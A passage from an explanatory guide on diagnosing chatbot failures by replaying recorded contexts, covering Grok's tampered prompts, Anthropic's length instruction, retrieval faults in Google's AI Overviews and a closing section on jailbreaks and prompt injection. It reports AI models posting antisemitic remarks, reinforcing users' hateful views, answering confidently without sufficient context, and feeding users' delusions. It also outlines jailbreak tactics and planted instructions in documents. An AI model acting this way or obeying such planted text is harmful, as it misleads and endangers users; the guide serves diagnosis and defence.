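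Some of the errors may be in the labels. Before they discussed the difficult cases, Chen and colleagues' annotators agreed only moderately on which step was at fault (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Which agent is blamed can also depend on a convention. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it, Chen and colleagues blame the checker, but an ablation might show that both contributed.

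*Who&When* also has a more basic problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the software around the agents crashed in 26 of the 58 longer runs and supplied a fallback answer in 25 of those. The labels blame one of the agents every time, so a method that correctly identified the crash would lose marks.

High scores can mislead too. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that, on some collections of failed customer-service tasks, always naming the last step identified the step at fault 88 to 96% of the time. *Who&When Pro* avoids doubtful labels by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting a known error, which produced 12,326 failures. However, these artificial errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

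Canale and Soulis test diagnoses without using labels. A model reads a failed run in a simulated online shop, picks a step and proposes one replacement action. The researchers then restore the shop to that point, make the replacement and let the agent continue. On 62 failures, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51 percentage points over the placebo, although the differences between the models were too small to rank them reliably. There were five failures that no model repaired. This kind of score is closer to what an operator needs, because it measures whether a correction works. However, the shop is simpler than a clinic, since software can check whether a refund is correct to the cent.

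Automated judges do better on coarser questions. *Verifying the Verifiers* had judges decide whether a programming agent or the task itself was at fault, and let them run code and read error logs. The best judge agreed with people almost as closely as people agreed with each other. An operator can reasonably ask a model which parts may be at fault and then test those parts by replay, but should not close an investigation on the model's answer alone.

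### Missing, conflicting, outdated and unauthorised lines

When the tests suggest that the system prompt is at fault, the team has to work out what is wrong with it. The prompt may lack a line it needs, or contain two that conflict. It may also include a line that nobody approved, or one that nobody has reviewed since the chatbot's purpose changed. The clinic's line about pharmacists could cause a conflict if the prompt also had a line telling the model to put patients' safety first. It would then be unclear which line applied to a missed tablet, and the model might follow different ones in different replays.

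xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers users' posts on the social network X, has had most of these faults in public. None of the incidents was about health advice, but in two of them the company described what it had found in the instructions.

### Grok in May 2025: an unauthorised change

In May 2025, Grok began to raise an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including ones about baseball, video games and the name of a streaming service (Newsday, 2025). Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got a reply about attacks on white farmers.

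Golbeck concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the topic, because a chatbot's answers normally vary and Grok kept making nearly identical points. Anyone without access to the traces can use the same reasoning. If unrelated questions lead to the same odd subject, the cause is probably something all the conversations share, and the system prompt is an obvious candidate.

xAI confirmed this almost two days after the change. According to its statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, someone had modified Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May and had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The person had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did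 not name the employee or publish the altered text, so outsiders cannot check how the words produced the answers.

In February, an employee had made a similar change, telling Grok to censor criticism of Elon Musk, who owns xAI, and of Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said the employee had not asked anyone at the company for confirmation.

### Grok in July 2025: old instructions return

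On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's explanation changed over the next few days. That evening, in a statement quoted by CBS News, the company said that users' reports helped it find where "training could be improved". Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) reports that Musk wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". He later blamed "a system prompt regression" that let people manipulate Grok, according to PC Gamer.

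Late on 11 July, xAI gave a more detailed account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) summarises. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the software that feeds Grok had brought back instructions the company had meant to retire. The update was live for 16 hours. To find the wording responsible, xAI ran "multiple ablations and experiments", which pointed to three lines. One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging.

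xAI said that these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in order to be engaging, and to reinforce whatever views users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech. Each line might look harmless to a reviewer. A friendly chatbot should notice the tone of a message, and the trouble comes when the message is hateful.

Musk's first explanation is compatible with this finding but doesn't give the cause. Grok did follow users too readily, and the ablations suggest that the three lines made it do so. A team that believed the model was simply too compliant might have retrained it or blamed the users, and left those lines in place. Manipulation also doesn't explain all the posts, since Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting.

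An investigator using only the change log might have blamed a different line. The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* reports that on 6 July, two days before the posts, xAI added a line to Grok's public prompt saying that its responses should not avoid politically incorrect claims if these were well substantiated. xAI did not list this line among those responsible. But in its statement, xAI gives no failure rates or numbers of replays and does not say whether it tested the lines separately, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new line added to the effect of the old ones.

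xAI removed the deprecated code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. Within days it had to edit the prompt again, this time because something was missing. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the company's explanation. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none to give, so it searched the web, and some searches found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". When they asked what it thought, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said on the subject.

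### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

If an investigator asks the chatbot why it gave the advice, its explanation can be fluent but wrong, because the model normally has no record of the calculations behind its earlier answer.

Grok's explanations only sometimes matched xAI's. PolitiFact (2025) reports that on the evening of 8 July, Grok called its earlier posts an error "from an earlier model iteration". xAI traced them to the old instructions instead. In May, Grok told a user that a "rogue employee" had changed its prompts. That matched the company's statement, but Grok also mentioned the new round-the-clock monitoring, which suggests that it was repeating the statement.

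A model may be more reliable when it quotes its instructions, because it can copy them from the context. In February, Grok's answers described an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI then confirmed that an employee had changed the instructions. In May, its answers described an instruction to treat the "white genocide" story as real. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports this but warns that Grok's account is unreliable, since language models often make things up, and xAI never released the text that would show whether the account was accurate. Outsiders can treat such a quotation as a lead, while an operator can read the system prompt in the trace.

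A model may have the relevant information but not include it in its written answer. Zheng and colleagues asked a small open model, Qwen 7B, to find the faulty step in short traces, and it succeeded at most 14% of the time. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations found it 48% of the time. The traces came from other systems, so this is only indirect evidence about how well a model can explain its own answers.

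It can also be unclear who wrote an explanation. xAI posted its July findings from the account Grok uses to post its replies. When Willison quoted them, he credited "@grok, presumably trying to explain Mecha-Hitler". An operator should publish its findings under the name of a person or the company.

In the clinic's case, staff can still ask the model about its answer, as long as they use the reply only to find something to test. If the reply mentions the leaflet for medicine B, the team swaps the leaflet and counts the failures.

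### Anthropic's length instruction

A properly approved instruction can also cause trouble. Claude Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so before its release in April 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing found no loss of quality.

After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations than before. In one evaluation, one of the lines lowered quality by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company removed that line on 20 April, four days after adding it.

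A single bad result among many evaluations could be chance, although the same drop in two models makes that less likely. Reverting was also easy, so Anthropic didn't need strong proof. The case shows how much an ablation depends on what the team measures. The earlier evaluations may have been sound for the tasks they covered but left out the kind of work that the limit harmed.

The same could happen with a health chatbot. If a clinic limited answers to 100 words, the chatbot might leave out the warning at the end. A test that checked only whether the stated facts were correct would probably show no drop in accuracy, because a shorter answer contains fewer facts to get wrong. The clinic would notice the missing warnings only if its test counted them as failures.

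### Woolworths' Olive: replies from an old script

Some of a chatbot's instructions are scripts that never reach the model. In February 2026, shoppers reported that Olive, the chatbot of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, had started talking about its mother. According to The Conversation, which drew on comments from a company spokesperson, the remarks appear to have been scripts written years earlier. When a customer typed something that looked like a date of birth, an old decision tree probably recognised it and returned a matching "fun fact". Woolworths said that it had removed the scripts after customers' feedback.

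Olive also gave wrong prices, probably for a different reason. A language model has no access to current prices unless other software supplies them, and The Conversation suggests that Olive's link to the price data was weak. An investigator who assumed that all of Olive's odd replies had the same cause would have fixed only some of them.

Ablating the model's context would not have revealed the cause of the remarks about a mother, because the model seems not to have written them. A trace would show this, since it would contain an answer but no model call. Without a trace, investigators can check for repetition, because a script returns exactly the same words whenever the trigger appears, whereas a model usually varies them.

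Old scripts can be dangerous in a health chatbot. If the clinic once used a rule-based program, a forgotten rule might still trigger outdated replies about a medicine whose leaflet has since changed. An operator replacing an old chatbot should list every rule that can still send a reply and delete those it no longer needs.

### Repairing and reviewing a prompt

The clinic can repair the line about pharmacists without waiting for 400 more replays. A pharmacist can see that the line is bad advice for questions about doses, and changing it takes little work. The extra replays would show how much the line contributed, which would help the clinic decide whether to look for other harm it may have caused. Even with the line changed, the chatbot would still fail about 4% of the time when the wrong passage appears, so the clinic must also find out why its search returned that passage.

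Deleting the line might bring back the problem it was meant to solve. In the invented example, the chatbot may have once sent people to the pharmacist when they asked about opening hours. The clinic could instead replace the line with: "Answer questions about opening hours and appointments directly. For questions about doses, follow the leaflet for the medicine the patient names, and suggest a pharmacist if the leaflet does not cover the question." The new wording specifies when each rule applies, which leaves less open to interpretation. The team then replays the reported context with the new wording. It also runs a set of ordinary questions to check that patients who only want the opening hours still get them.

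It helps to note beside each line of the prompt who asked for it, what it is for, and when to check it again, so that reviewers can remove lines that are no longer needed. The reviewers should include someone who knows the subject, because an engineer may see nothing wrong with telling a chatbot to answer directly.

After the length instruction, Anthropic said it would run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changed Claude Code's prompt, and continue to test the effect of individual lines. It also said it would apply instructions meant for one model only to that model, and release changes that might reduce quality gradually, after a waiting period. A small clinic can't do all of this, but it can replay a few dozen saved questions before every change and try the new prompt on a small share of conversations first.

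Reviewing the prompt file is not enough, because instructions can also reach the chatbot through other software. xAI promised stricter reviews of prompt changes in May 2025, and less than eight weeks later an update to other software gave Grok the deprecated instructions. An operator can guard against this by comparing the assembled context before and after every release, including releases that nobody expects to affect the prompt. If the instructions have changed without approval, the release should stop until someone has read the new wording.

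## When retrieval supplied the wrong information

In the invented example, putting the right leaflet in the context cuts the failure rate from 9% to 0.5%, so the clinic has to find out why its search returned the leaflet for medicine B. Retrieval has several steps, and a fault at any of them can give the model the wrong text.

### From leaflet to answer

Before any patient asks a question, software splits each document into chunks, short passages that it can search separately, because a whole leaflet covers many subjects and fills a lot of the context. A bad split can separate a rule from its exception. In the invented example, the software splits each leaflet at its headings. The name of medicine A is in the leaflet's title, but the section on missed doses refers only to "this medicine", so that chunk doesn't contain the name.

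The software then builds an index, which holds every chunk in a searchable form. For a search by meaning, that form is a list of numbers for each chunk. The software may skip a file it can't read, such as a scanned page, or keep the old version of a leaflet after someone has replaced it.

Many systems rewrite a patient's message as a search query. "What if I forgot it last night?" is useless as a query unless the software adds the name of the medicine from an earlier turn. A language model often does this rewriting, and it may drop a detail or add the wrong one.

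The software then ranks the chunks by how closely they match the query. A common measure is cosine similarity,

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

where q and d are the lists of numbers for the query and the chunk, q · d is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |q| and |d| are the lengths of the two lists as vectors. A high score means that the texts are similar in meaning. It doesn't mean that the chunk is true or concerns the right medicine. In the clinic's collection, the missed-dose sections for medicines A and B have almost the same wording, and neither contains a name. The section for B happens to be slightly closer to the patient's message, so it ranks first.

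Next, the software inserts the top chunks into the model's context. It may cut off the end of a long passage or leave out the date. The clinic's software inserts one chunk and adds the leaflet's title above it, so the model did receive the name of medicine B.

Finally, the model writes the answer, and it can overlook a passage, misread it or mix two passages together.

### Telling the faults apart

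To find the step at fault, someone who knows the subject should search the document collection using file names and keywords instead of the chatbot's own search. The team can then change the passages in the recorded context and replay it.

| Fault | What the search by hand finds | Change to the context and expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The right document is absent | Nothing in the collection answers the question | Insert a correct passage from elsewhere, and the failure rate drops |
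| The right document exists, but the search missed it | The right passage is in the collection but not in the trace | Insert that passage, and the rate drops |
| The search returned a wrong or outdated passage | The passage in the trace concerns something else, or a newer version exists | Replace the passage, and the rate drops |
| The source is false or satirical | The passage in the trace addresses the question, but an expert rejects it | Replace it with a correct passage, and the rate drops |
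| The model ignored or misread the right passage | The right passage is already in the trace | Remove all passages, and the rate stays the same if the model ignored them. Move the right passage to the top, and the rate may drop |

Supplying a correct passage lowers the failure rate for the first four faults, so you can't tell them apart from replays alone. In the invented example, the pharmacist finds the current leaflet for medicine A in the collection within minutes, so it isn't missing. The search missed the right leaflet and returned a wrong one. These two faults often occur together because a chunk that ranks too high pushes another one down.

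The team can narrow down the cause by rerunning the search and requesting more results. If the leaflet for medicine A comes second, the ranking is at fault. If it isn't among the first hundred, the indexing software may have skipped it. Searching with the patient's original message instead of the rewritten query shows whether the rewriting caused the problem.

Removing all the passages shows what the model would answer from its training alone. If it recommends the double dose just as often without them, the passage about medicine B probably didn't supply the advice. If the advice disappears, the passage probably supplied it.

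When there are several passages, their order matters. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) notes that models often struggle to use individual facts in a long context. If swapping two passages changes the failure rate, the model had the information it needed but used it unreliably. The clinic inserts only one passage, so passage order can't be the problem there.

### Tracing a sentence to its source

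When a context contains dozens of passages, testing them one at a time takes many replays. ContextCite, a method from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, estimates the influence of every sentence in the context with far fewer tests.

1. Divide the context into sentences.
2. Make a few dozen versions of the context, each with a random selection of the sentences removed.
3. For each version, calculate the probability p that the model would write the same statement as before. The model doesn't have to write a new answer, because it can compute the probability of an existing text.
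4. Fit the equation log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d, where v_i is 1 if the version contains sentence i and 0 if it doesn't.

The weight w_i is the score for sentence i. A high score means the statement becomes much less likely without that sentence. The logarithm on the left converts a probability, between 0 and 1, into a number of any size, which suits a simple sum better. For example, if removing one sentence lowers p from 50% to 10%, the left side falls from 0 to about −2.2.

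The fitting procedure also pushes most weights to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, which is why so few tests are enough. In their example, the model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. Using 32 versions of that context, the method traced the answer mainly to two sentences.

"ContextCite: Attributing Model Generation to Context" distinguishes the sources that led a model to make a statement from the sources that support it. The citations that some chatbots print under their answers are meant to identify supporting sources. A method that looked for support for a double dose of medicine A would find nothing in the clinic's context, because the passage concerns medicine B. ContextCite would probably give that passage a high score, since removing it makes the advice less likely. It can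 also find instructions planted in a document for the same reason.

The method requires running the model 32 extra times for each answer, and the software must be able to report the probability of a given text, which not every commercial provider allows. If two passages contain the same error, removing just one changes little, and a simple sum can't represent this well. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. Given these limits, the scores are most useful for choosing which passages to test by replay.

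### Measuring the search and the answer separately

A single complaint shows that the search failed once. To find out how often it fails, the team needs a set of test questions for which an expert has marked the right passages. The usual measure is recall,

recall at k = relevant passages among the first k results / all relevant passages in the collection

averaged over the questions. The clinic inserts only the first result, so k is 1, and each of its questions has one right leaflet. Recall is then the share of questions for which that leaflet comes first.

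In the invented example, the pharmacist prepares 40 questions about missed doses of different medicines. The right leaflet comes first for 31 of them, a recall of 77.5%. For the other nine, the search fails in the same way as it did for medicine A. The clinic then adds a product filter, which restricts the search to leaflets for the medicine named in the question, and the right leaflet comes first for all 40.

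All nine changes were improvements, which would happen about once in 500 tries (0.5^9) if the filter were as likely to harm a result as to help it. The filter clearly works on questions like these, but after only 40 clean results its true failure rate could still be about 7%. The pharmacist should also take the questions from real messages, since patients misspell names and rarely use a leaflet's wording.

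High recall doesn't guarantee a good answer, because the model may not follow the passage. Faithfulness measures whether it does:

faithfulness = claims in the answer that the passages support / all claims in the answer

If an answer makes four claims and the leaflet supports three of them, its faithfulness is 75%. If recall is low, the team should look at the search. If recall is high but faithfulness is low, the team should look at the model or its instructions.

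Faithfulness scores are easy to misuse with health advice. A careless grader might count "take two doses of medicine A together" as supported because a passage recommends two doses of medicine B. An answer that repeats a false source word for word gets a perfect score. An answer that leaves out a vital warning can also get one, because the measure counts only the claims the answer contains.

### When the passages don't contain the answer

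A search returns the closest passages it finds, even when none of them answers the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied what models do with such passages. It calls the context sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from the information in it. The fact that Bob's mother was born in New York isn't sufficient to say where Bob was born. By the same reasoning, a leaflet for medicine B isn't sufficient for a question about medicine A.

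An operator can apply this definition to live questions without knowing the right answers. But this means a context can be sufficient and still be wrong. A satirical article that recommends eating rocks would count as sufficient for a question about how many rocks to eat.

Joren and colleagues had people label whether the context was sufficient to answer the question in 115 difficult question-context pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the labels 93% of the time, so they used it to sort about 1,450 general-knowledge questions from three sets in the same way. In one set, which came with its own passages, it classified 55.4% of the questions as having insufficient context.

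Retrieval made the models more accurate overall, but they declined to answer less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without retrieval and 18.6% with it. The share of questions declined fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Part of this drop is welcome, because the passages let the models answer questions they couldn't have answered alone. However, when the context was insufficient, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they declined, especially if the question required several facts. Claude declined more often than the others and also gave fewer correct answers.

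The leading models answered correctly 35 to 62% of the time with insufficient context. Some questions had only two possible answers, and for others the model could supply the missing fact itself or happened to interpret an ambiguous question correctly. The models also made mistakes with sufficient context, so better retrieval alone would not have removed all the errors.

All these models date from 2024, and a clinic would have to repeat the test on its own model and leaflets. The questions were also about subjects such as films and cycling. A correct guess about a film is harmless, but a patient can't tell whether a guess about a dose is correct.

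### Google's AI Overviews

In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews to all its American users. These are summaries that a language model writes from web pages, and they appear above the search results. Within about two weeks, people were sharing examples of absurd advice from the summaries. Google explained some of them in a blog post, *AI Overviews*.

One overview answered the question "How many rocks should I eat?" According to Google, practically nobody had asked this before the screenshots spread, and hardly any serious web page discussed it. A company that sells geological software had republished a satirical article on the subject on its website. The search found this page, which matched the question, and the overview correctly linked to it. Advice to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza came from sarcastic forum posts. In these cases the sources were at fault. Google wrote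 that in a small number of other cases, the system had misread the language on a page.

Google also said many of the screenshots were fake, including ones about smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars. It suggested people run the searches themselves to check. But a later search is weak evidence of what the system showed earlier, because Google was changing it at the time.

Google said it went beyond fixing individual searches. It made more than a dozen technical changes, including detecting nonsensical questions, limiting the use of satire and posts by ordinary users as sources, and showing fewer overviews where they weren't helpful. It also added restrictions for health searches. Google found violations of its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. That figure is weak evidence of accuracy, because an answer can be wrong without breaking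 those policies.

Google also claimed in its post that AI Overviews generally don't make things up the way other language models might. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) tested this independently in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. They ran 55,393 popular searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. They then used a language model to divide the overviews into separate claims and compare each claim with the pages its overview cited.

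| Result | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|
| A cited page supports the claim directly | 84.6% |
| The cited pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| The cited pages conflict with one another | 1.4% |
| A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |

On this measure, faithfulness was 89.0%. One contradicted claim was that Artemis II would orbit the Moon, but the cited page described a flight around it without entering orbit. Human reviewers agreed with the automated checker on 98 of 100 sampled claims, but the checker couldn't read social media posts or videos. If those posts and videos supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Weather pages also changed before the researchers saved them, which made some accurate overviews look wrong.

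Health overviews had the highest share of supported claims of any subject, at 94.8%, but there were only 74 health overviews. Xu and colleagues also checked only whether sources supported the claims, not whether the claims were true, so an overview that accurately repeated the article about rocks would have scored 100%. They found little relationship between faithfulness and source quality, so choosing better websites would probably not remove the unsupported claims.

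### Health answers in 2026

In January 2026, the *Guardian* reported that some AI Overviews gave false or misleading health information. One of its articles, reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *Google removes some AI summaries after users’ health put at risk*, describes a search for the normal range for liver blood tests. The overview listed many numbers with little context and didn't account for the patient's age, sex or ethnicity. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, said the overviews also didn't warn that people can have normal results and still have serious liver disease. Someone who relied on the numbers might skip a follow-up appointment.

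Google disputed the wider findings, saying that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots and that its overviews linked to reputable sources, according to Search Engine Journal's summary of *The Guardian*'s investigation. An overview that links to a reputable source can still mislead, because it may leave out a condition that the source includes, or the source may describe patients unlike the reader.

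After the report, the overviews disappeared for two of the searches, on the normal ranges for liver blood tests and liver function tests. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) confirmed this two days after the *Guardian* reported the removal. But the *Guardian* found that "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" still produced overviews. Google said it didn't comment on individual removals and worked on broad improvements where an overview lacked context. Whatever Google did, a small change of wording was enough to get around it. An operator that blocks one reported question should expect that rewordings may still get through, and should test several before it considers the problem contained.

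Overviews that experts had criticised also still appeared for some searches about cancer and mental health. Google said these linked to well-known sources and included guidance on when to seek expert advice.

The *Guardian* then examined the warnings. HotNews.ro's *Google, acuzat că pune utilizatorii în pericol* reports that users had to press "Show more" to see a notice that the answer was for information only. The notice came at the end of the text, in smaller, paler type. The Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reports that Google did not deny this. A spokesperson replied that the summaries themselves often mention the need for medical care when appropriate. That may be true of many overviews, but Hebditch said the liver-test overviews lacked the most important warning.

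A French test from October 2026 suggests that unreliable sources remain a problem. *On fait tous confiance aux aperçus IA de Google* reports that all 24 Google AI overviews recommended a book on Lyme disease without any warning, although 24 medical societies reject the book's author's view that the disease has a chronic form. Mendès France, who ran the test, is a commentator who chose the subject himself, so the result can't show how common such recommendations are. The book matches a search for books about Lyme disease, so a system that ranks sources mainly by how well they match would probably recommend it.

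People outside Google can see the question, the overview and the links, but not the passages that the model received, so they often can't tell whether the search supplied a bad passage or the model misused a good one. Only Google could have run the tests to find out which had happened in the wrong answers that the *Guardian* reported. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that harm from such answers leaves no record outside the platform, so independent researchers can't measure it.

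### Repairs and their costs

The easiest repair for the clinic is to add the medicine's name to every chunk and rebuild the index. This takes little computing for a few hundred leaflets, but it can change the ranking for every question, so the team has to repeat all 40 tests, not just the nine that failed.

The product filter is stricter, but it only works if the software recognises the medicine. Patients use brand names, misspell them, or write "my blood pressure tablet". Some ask about two medicines at once. If the filter finds no match, the software should ask the patient which medicine they mean, even though this adds a message to the conversation. Searching all the leaflets instead would bring back the original fault.

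Another option is to insert the first three or five results instead of one. This can only raise recall, since the right leaflet has more chances to appear, but wrong leaflets will often appear beside it. Joren and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which unrelated passages misled models. The filter is safer for questions about doses, where the leaflets look alike.

To keep outdated and unreliable documents out of retrieval, people have to regularly remove old versions, record where each document came from and decide which sources to accept. A short list of approved sources keeps out satire and forum jokes but leaves more questions unanswered, which is a smaller problem for a clinic's chatbot than for a general search engine.

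Sometimes the document the chatbot needs doesn't exist. Albassam and Hughes found that many British medicines have no missed-dose instructions, so a better search can't find them. The chatbot then has to decline to answer and refer the patient to a pharmacist.

The operator can have a second model check whether the passages are sufficient and decline whenever they aren't. Joren and colleagues considered this too blunt for general use, because it would also discard the many correct answers that models give with insufficient context. They instead combined the check with the main model's own estimate of whether its answer was correct, and declined when the combined score fell below a threshold. The operator chooses the threshold by weighing two measures:

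coverage = questions answered / all questions

selective accuracy = correct answers / questions answered

If a chatbot answers 70 of 100 questions and gets 63 right, its coverage is 70% and its selective accuracy is 90%. Raising the threshold usually increases accuracy and lowers coverage. Adding the sufficiency check raised selective accuracy by up to 10% in the models tested, though it made no difference for one combination of model and questions. Models trained to reply "I don't know" often gave more correct answers, but they still answered wrongly more often than they declined.

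For doses, the clinic should use the blunter rule and have the chatbot decline whenever the leaflet for the named medicine doesn't answer the question, even if the model seems confident. A checking model will approve some wrong answers and reject some right ones, and it adds a delay and a small cost to every answer. Declining places a larger burden on patients and staff, because some patients will call the pharmacist, who needs time to answer, and others will ask a general chatbot that has no leaflets. The clinic should count how often its chatbot declines and for which medicines, so that the pharmacist can write checked instructions for the medicines that come up most often.

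The filter does not address the one answer that the pharmacist graded harmful even though the model had the right leaflet. If that grade is correct, the model ignored or misread the passage, and no change to the search will prevent that. A check that compares each dose in the answer with the leaflet could catch the error, but the clinic would have to test it on correct answers too, because a false alarm would withhold advice the patient needs.

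## Jailbreaks, planted instructions and long conversations

The clinic in the invented example has traced most of its failures to the search, but it hasn't yet tested whether the 13 turns before the question about medicine A might have pushed the model towards a bad answer. Operators often suspect the user first. The organisations behind Tessa blamed "bad actors", and Musk first explained Grok's antisemitic posts by saying that Grok was too eager to be manipulated. A team can test such a suspicion by replaying the conversation before it blames the user in public.

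### Four explanations for one complaint

In a jailbreak, the user deliberately tries to get an answer that the model is meant to refuse. Some users put the request inside a story or a role, or disguise it in a code or another language. Others split it into harmless-looking parts, or repeat it until the model answers.

In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in a document, web page or tool result, and the model follows them as if they came from the operator or the user. The user may have done nothing unusual. The leaflet for medicine B contains true information about another drug and no instructions to the chatbot, so it is not an injection.

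An innocent request can also look like an attack. A parent who asks how many tablets would kill a toddler has probably just found an open packet. If a filter blocks the question, the harm comes from not answering it. If the model answers, a reviewer who sees only that exchange may wrongly record a jailbreak.

Finally, a sincere user may unintentionally shift the chatbot's responses over a long conversation. Each message follows naturally from the last, the chatbot agrees a little more each time, and by the end it supports a plan it would have questioned at the start.

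A complete trace shows where each piece of text came from, so the team can usually tell an injection from the other three. It is much weaker evidence of what the user intended. But the team can measure which text changed the model's answers, and it needs to know that before choosing a repair.

### Testing each explanation

| Suspected explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Restate the request plainly, without the story, role or disguise | The plain request gets safe answers and the original doesn't |
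| Prompt injection | Remove the suspect text from the document and leave the rest | The failure rate drops |
| Innocent request that resembles an attack | Restate the request with its ordinary purpose | The refusal or block disappears |
| Long conversation | Replay the last question without the earlier turns | The failure rate drops |

If the plain request gets harmful advice as often as the disguised one, the disguise wasn't needed, and anyone who asks plainly could get the same advice. The team should try several plain versions, because wording alone can change the rate. Each version must ask for the same thing as the disguised request, because one that drops the dangerous part will get safe answers without showing whether the disguise mattered.

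To test a suspected injection, the team should replay the conversation with the planted text and again with a harmless sentence of about the same length in its place. It should disconnect live tools first, because the model may try to carry out the planted instructions. If the failure rate is lower with the harmless sentence, the team then searches the rest of the collection for similar text and finds out who was able to add it. Some injections are accidental. For example, a leaflet for pharmacists might contain "tell the patient to stop treatment", an instruction meant for one rare situation that a model could follow in others.

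To test the effect of a long conversation, the team removes the earlier turns and keeps the system prompt, the retrieved passages and the final message. It must also remove any memory notes that came from those turns. If the final message makes no sense alone, such as "so should I do it?", the team has to add the missing facts in one neutral sentence.

In the invented example, the patient's last message names medicine A, so it makes sense without the earlier turns. The clinic removes the first 13 turns, leaves the passage about medicine B in place and replays the context 200 times. It gets 17 harmful answers, compared with 18 when the conversation was complete. The earlier turns therefore weren't necessary for the model to recommend a double dose. They could still have had a small effect, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 5 percentage points in one direction to 6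 in the other. The clinic can also rule out a jailbreak, because the patient's question was plain, and an injection, because the passage contained no instructions.

### Finding the turn where the failure rate jumps

If removing the earlier conversation lowers the failure rate, the team has to find out which part of it mattered. One method is to give the model the first turn and then the final question, then the first two turns and the question, and so on, replaying each version many times. If the harmful answer appears in 2% of replays after turn 5, 3% after turn 6 and 20% after turn 7, something in turn 7 probably made the difference. The team can then edit the user's message and the chatbot's reply in that turn separately to see which one mattered.

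Testing 13 points in a 14-turn conversation, with 200 replays at each, takes 2,600 replays. If the rate rises only once, the team can save work by testing the middle first and then halving the range, as it would with versions of a system prompt. This doesn't work if the rate climbs by a percentage point or two per turn, because there is no single jump to find.

This method shows when the model became likely to answer one particular question badly, but not whether earlier replies were already harmful. To find that out, the team replays each of the user's messages in its original place and grades the new reply. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) did this with 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. At each point, the model received the transcript exactly as recorded, including the original chatbot's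 replies, and wrote one new reply. The researchers scored that reply and discarded it, so a bad answer at one turn couldn't affect the next test.

When they ran GPT-4o again on these conversations, it wrote replies linked to delusions 50.3% of the time, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts, most of which came from the same model. They had expected a gap because they had chosen the conversations for their harmful replies. Users who complain also pick out conversations with harmful replies, so if a replay produces such replies much less often than the session suggests, that is no reason to doubt the users.

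The model may also have changed during the conversation. In September 2025, OpenAI's Nick Turley wrote that OpenAI had begun testing a system in ChatGPT that could switch to a different model when a conversation became sensitive, choosing separately for each message (quoted in Willison, 2025). An investigator who replays every turn on one model could find a sudden change in the answers that the user never saw, or miss one that a switch caused. The trace therefore needs to record which model version produced each answer.

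### Which replies matter

Turn Surgery changes one of the chatbot's earlier replies and then sends the user's later messages as recorded. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* applied it to 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once, replacing one reply at a time with the word "Acknowledged" and letting the model continue. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one such replacement improved the final result. Two thirds of those conversations had more than one reply whose replacement helped, so a team that stops at the first one it finds may miss others.

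On average, 57.6% of the reply replacements in a conversation left the result unchanged and 10.8% made it worse. The harmful replies were not especially close to the end, so an investigator who reads only the last few turns could easily miss the one that mattered.

Some of these improvements were probably luck, because the researchers compared each edited run with the original conversation and had no placebo runs like those in *ReplayRCA*. When they repeated 60 of the largest effects twice more, only 43 had the same direction all three times, even at temperature 0. The tasks were also in areas like programming and arithmetic, so the results are little help in estimating how often a reply leads to bad medical advice.

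### Why models do worse over several turns

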